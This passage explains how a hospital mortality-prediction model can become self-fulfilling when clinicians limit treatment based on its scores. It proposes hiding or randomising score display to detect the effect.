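The model predicted 70 deaths and 70 patients died, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though its mistake led to 30 of those deaths. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the retrained model will estimate a 70% risk for such patients.

This is the reverse of the asthma example, in which effective treatment made a dangerous condition look safe. A factor list is unlikely to reveal the problem, because old age, organ failure and other familiar reasons for a poor prognosis would still be at the top.

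Less treatment can be the right choice for a patient who understands the likely outcomes and prefers a shorter life at home to more weeks in intensive care. The harm in the example comes from giving families a false picture of the patient's chances, and it could happen even if every doctor respected the families' wishes.

The available trials offer only limited reassurance. The Pennsylvania researchers compared the care of patients who died, so their results can't show whether the reminders changed the number of deaths. The heart-failure alerts didn't increase deaths, but they didn't change treatment either.

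Hospitals could look for self-fulfilling predictions by calculating scores without showing them to clinicians, as was done with the Pennsylvania model during the usual-care periods. If patients with the same score died more often when clinicians could see it, showing the score might be contributing to their deaths. Randomly choosing when to show it would make the comparison more reliable. Researchers would also need to record who decided to limit treatment and what the patient had been told about the prognosis, because a higher death rate alone can't show whether patients had made an informed choice.
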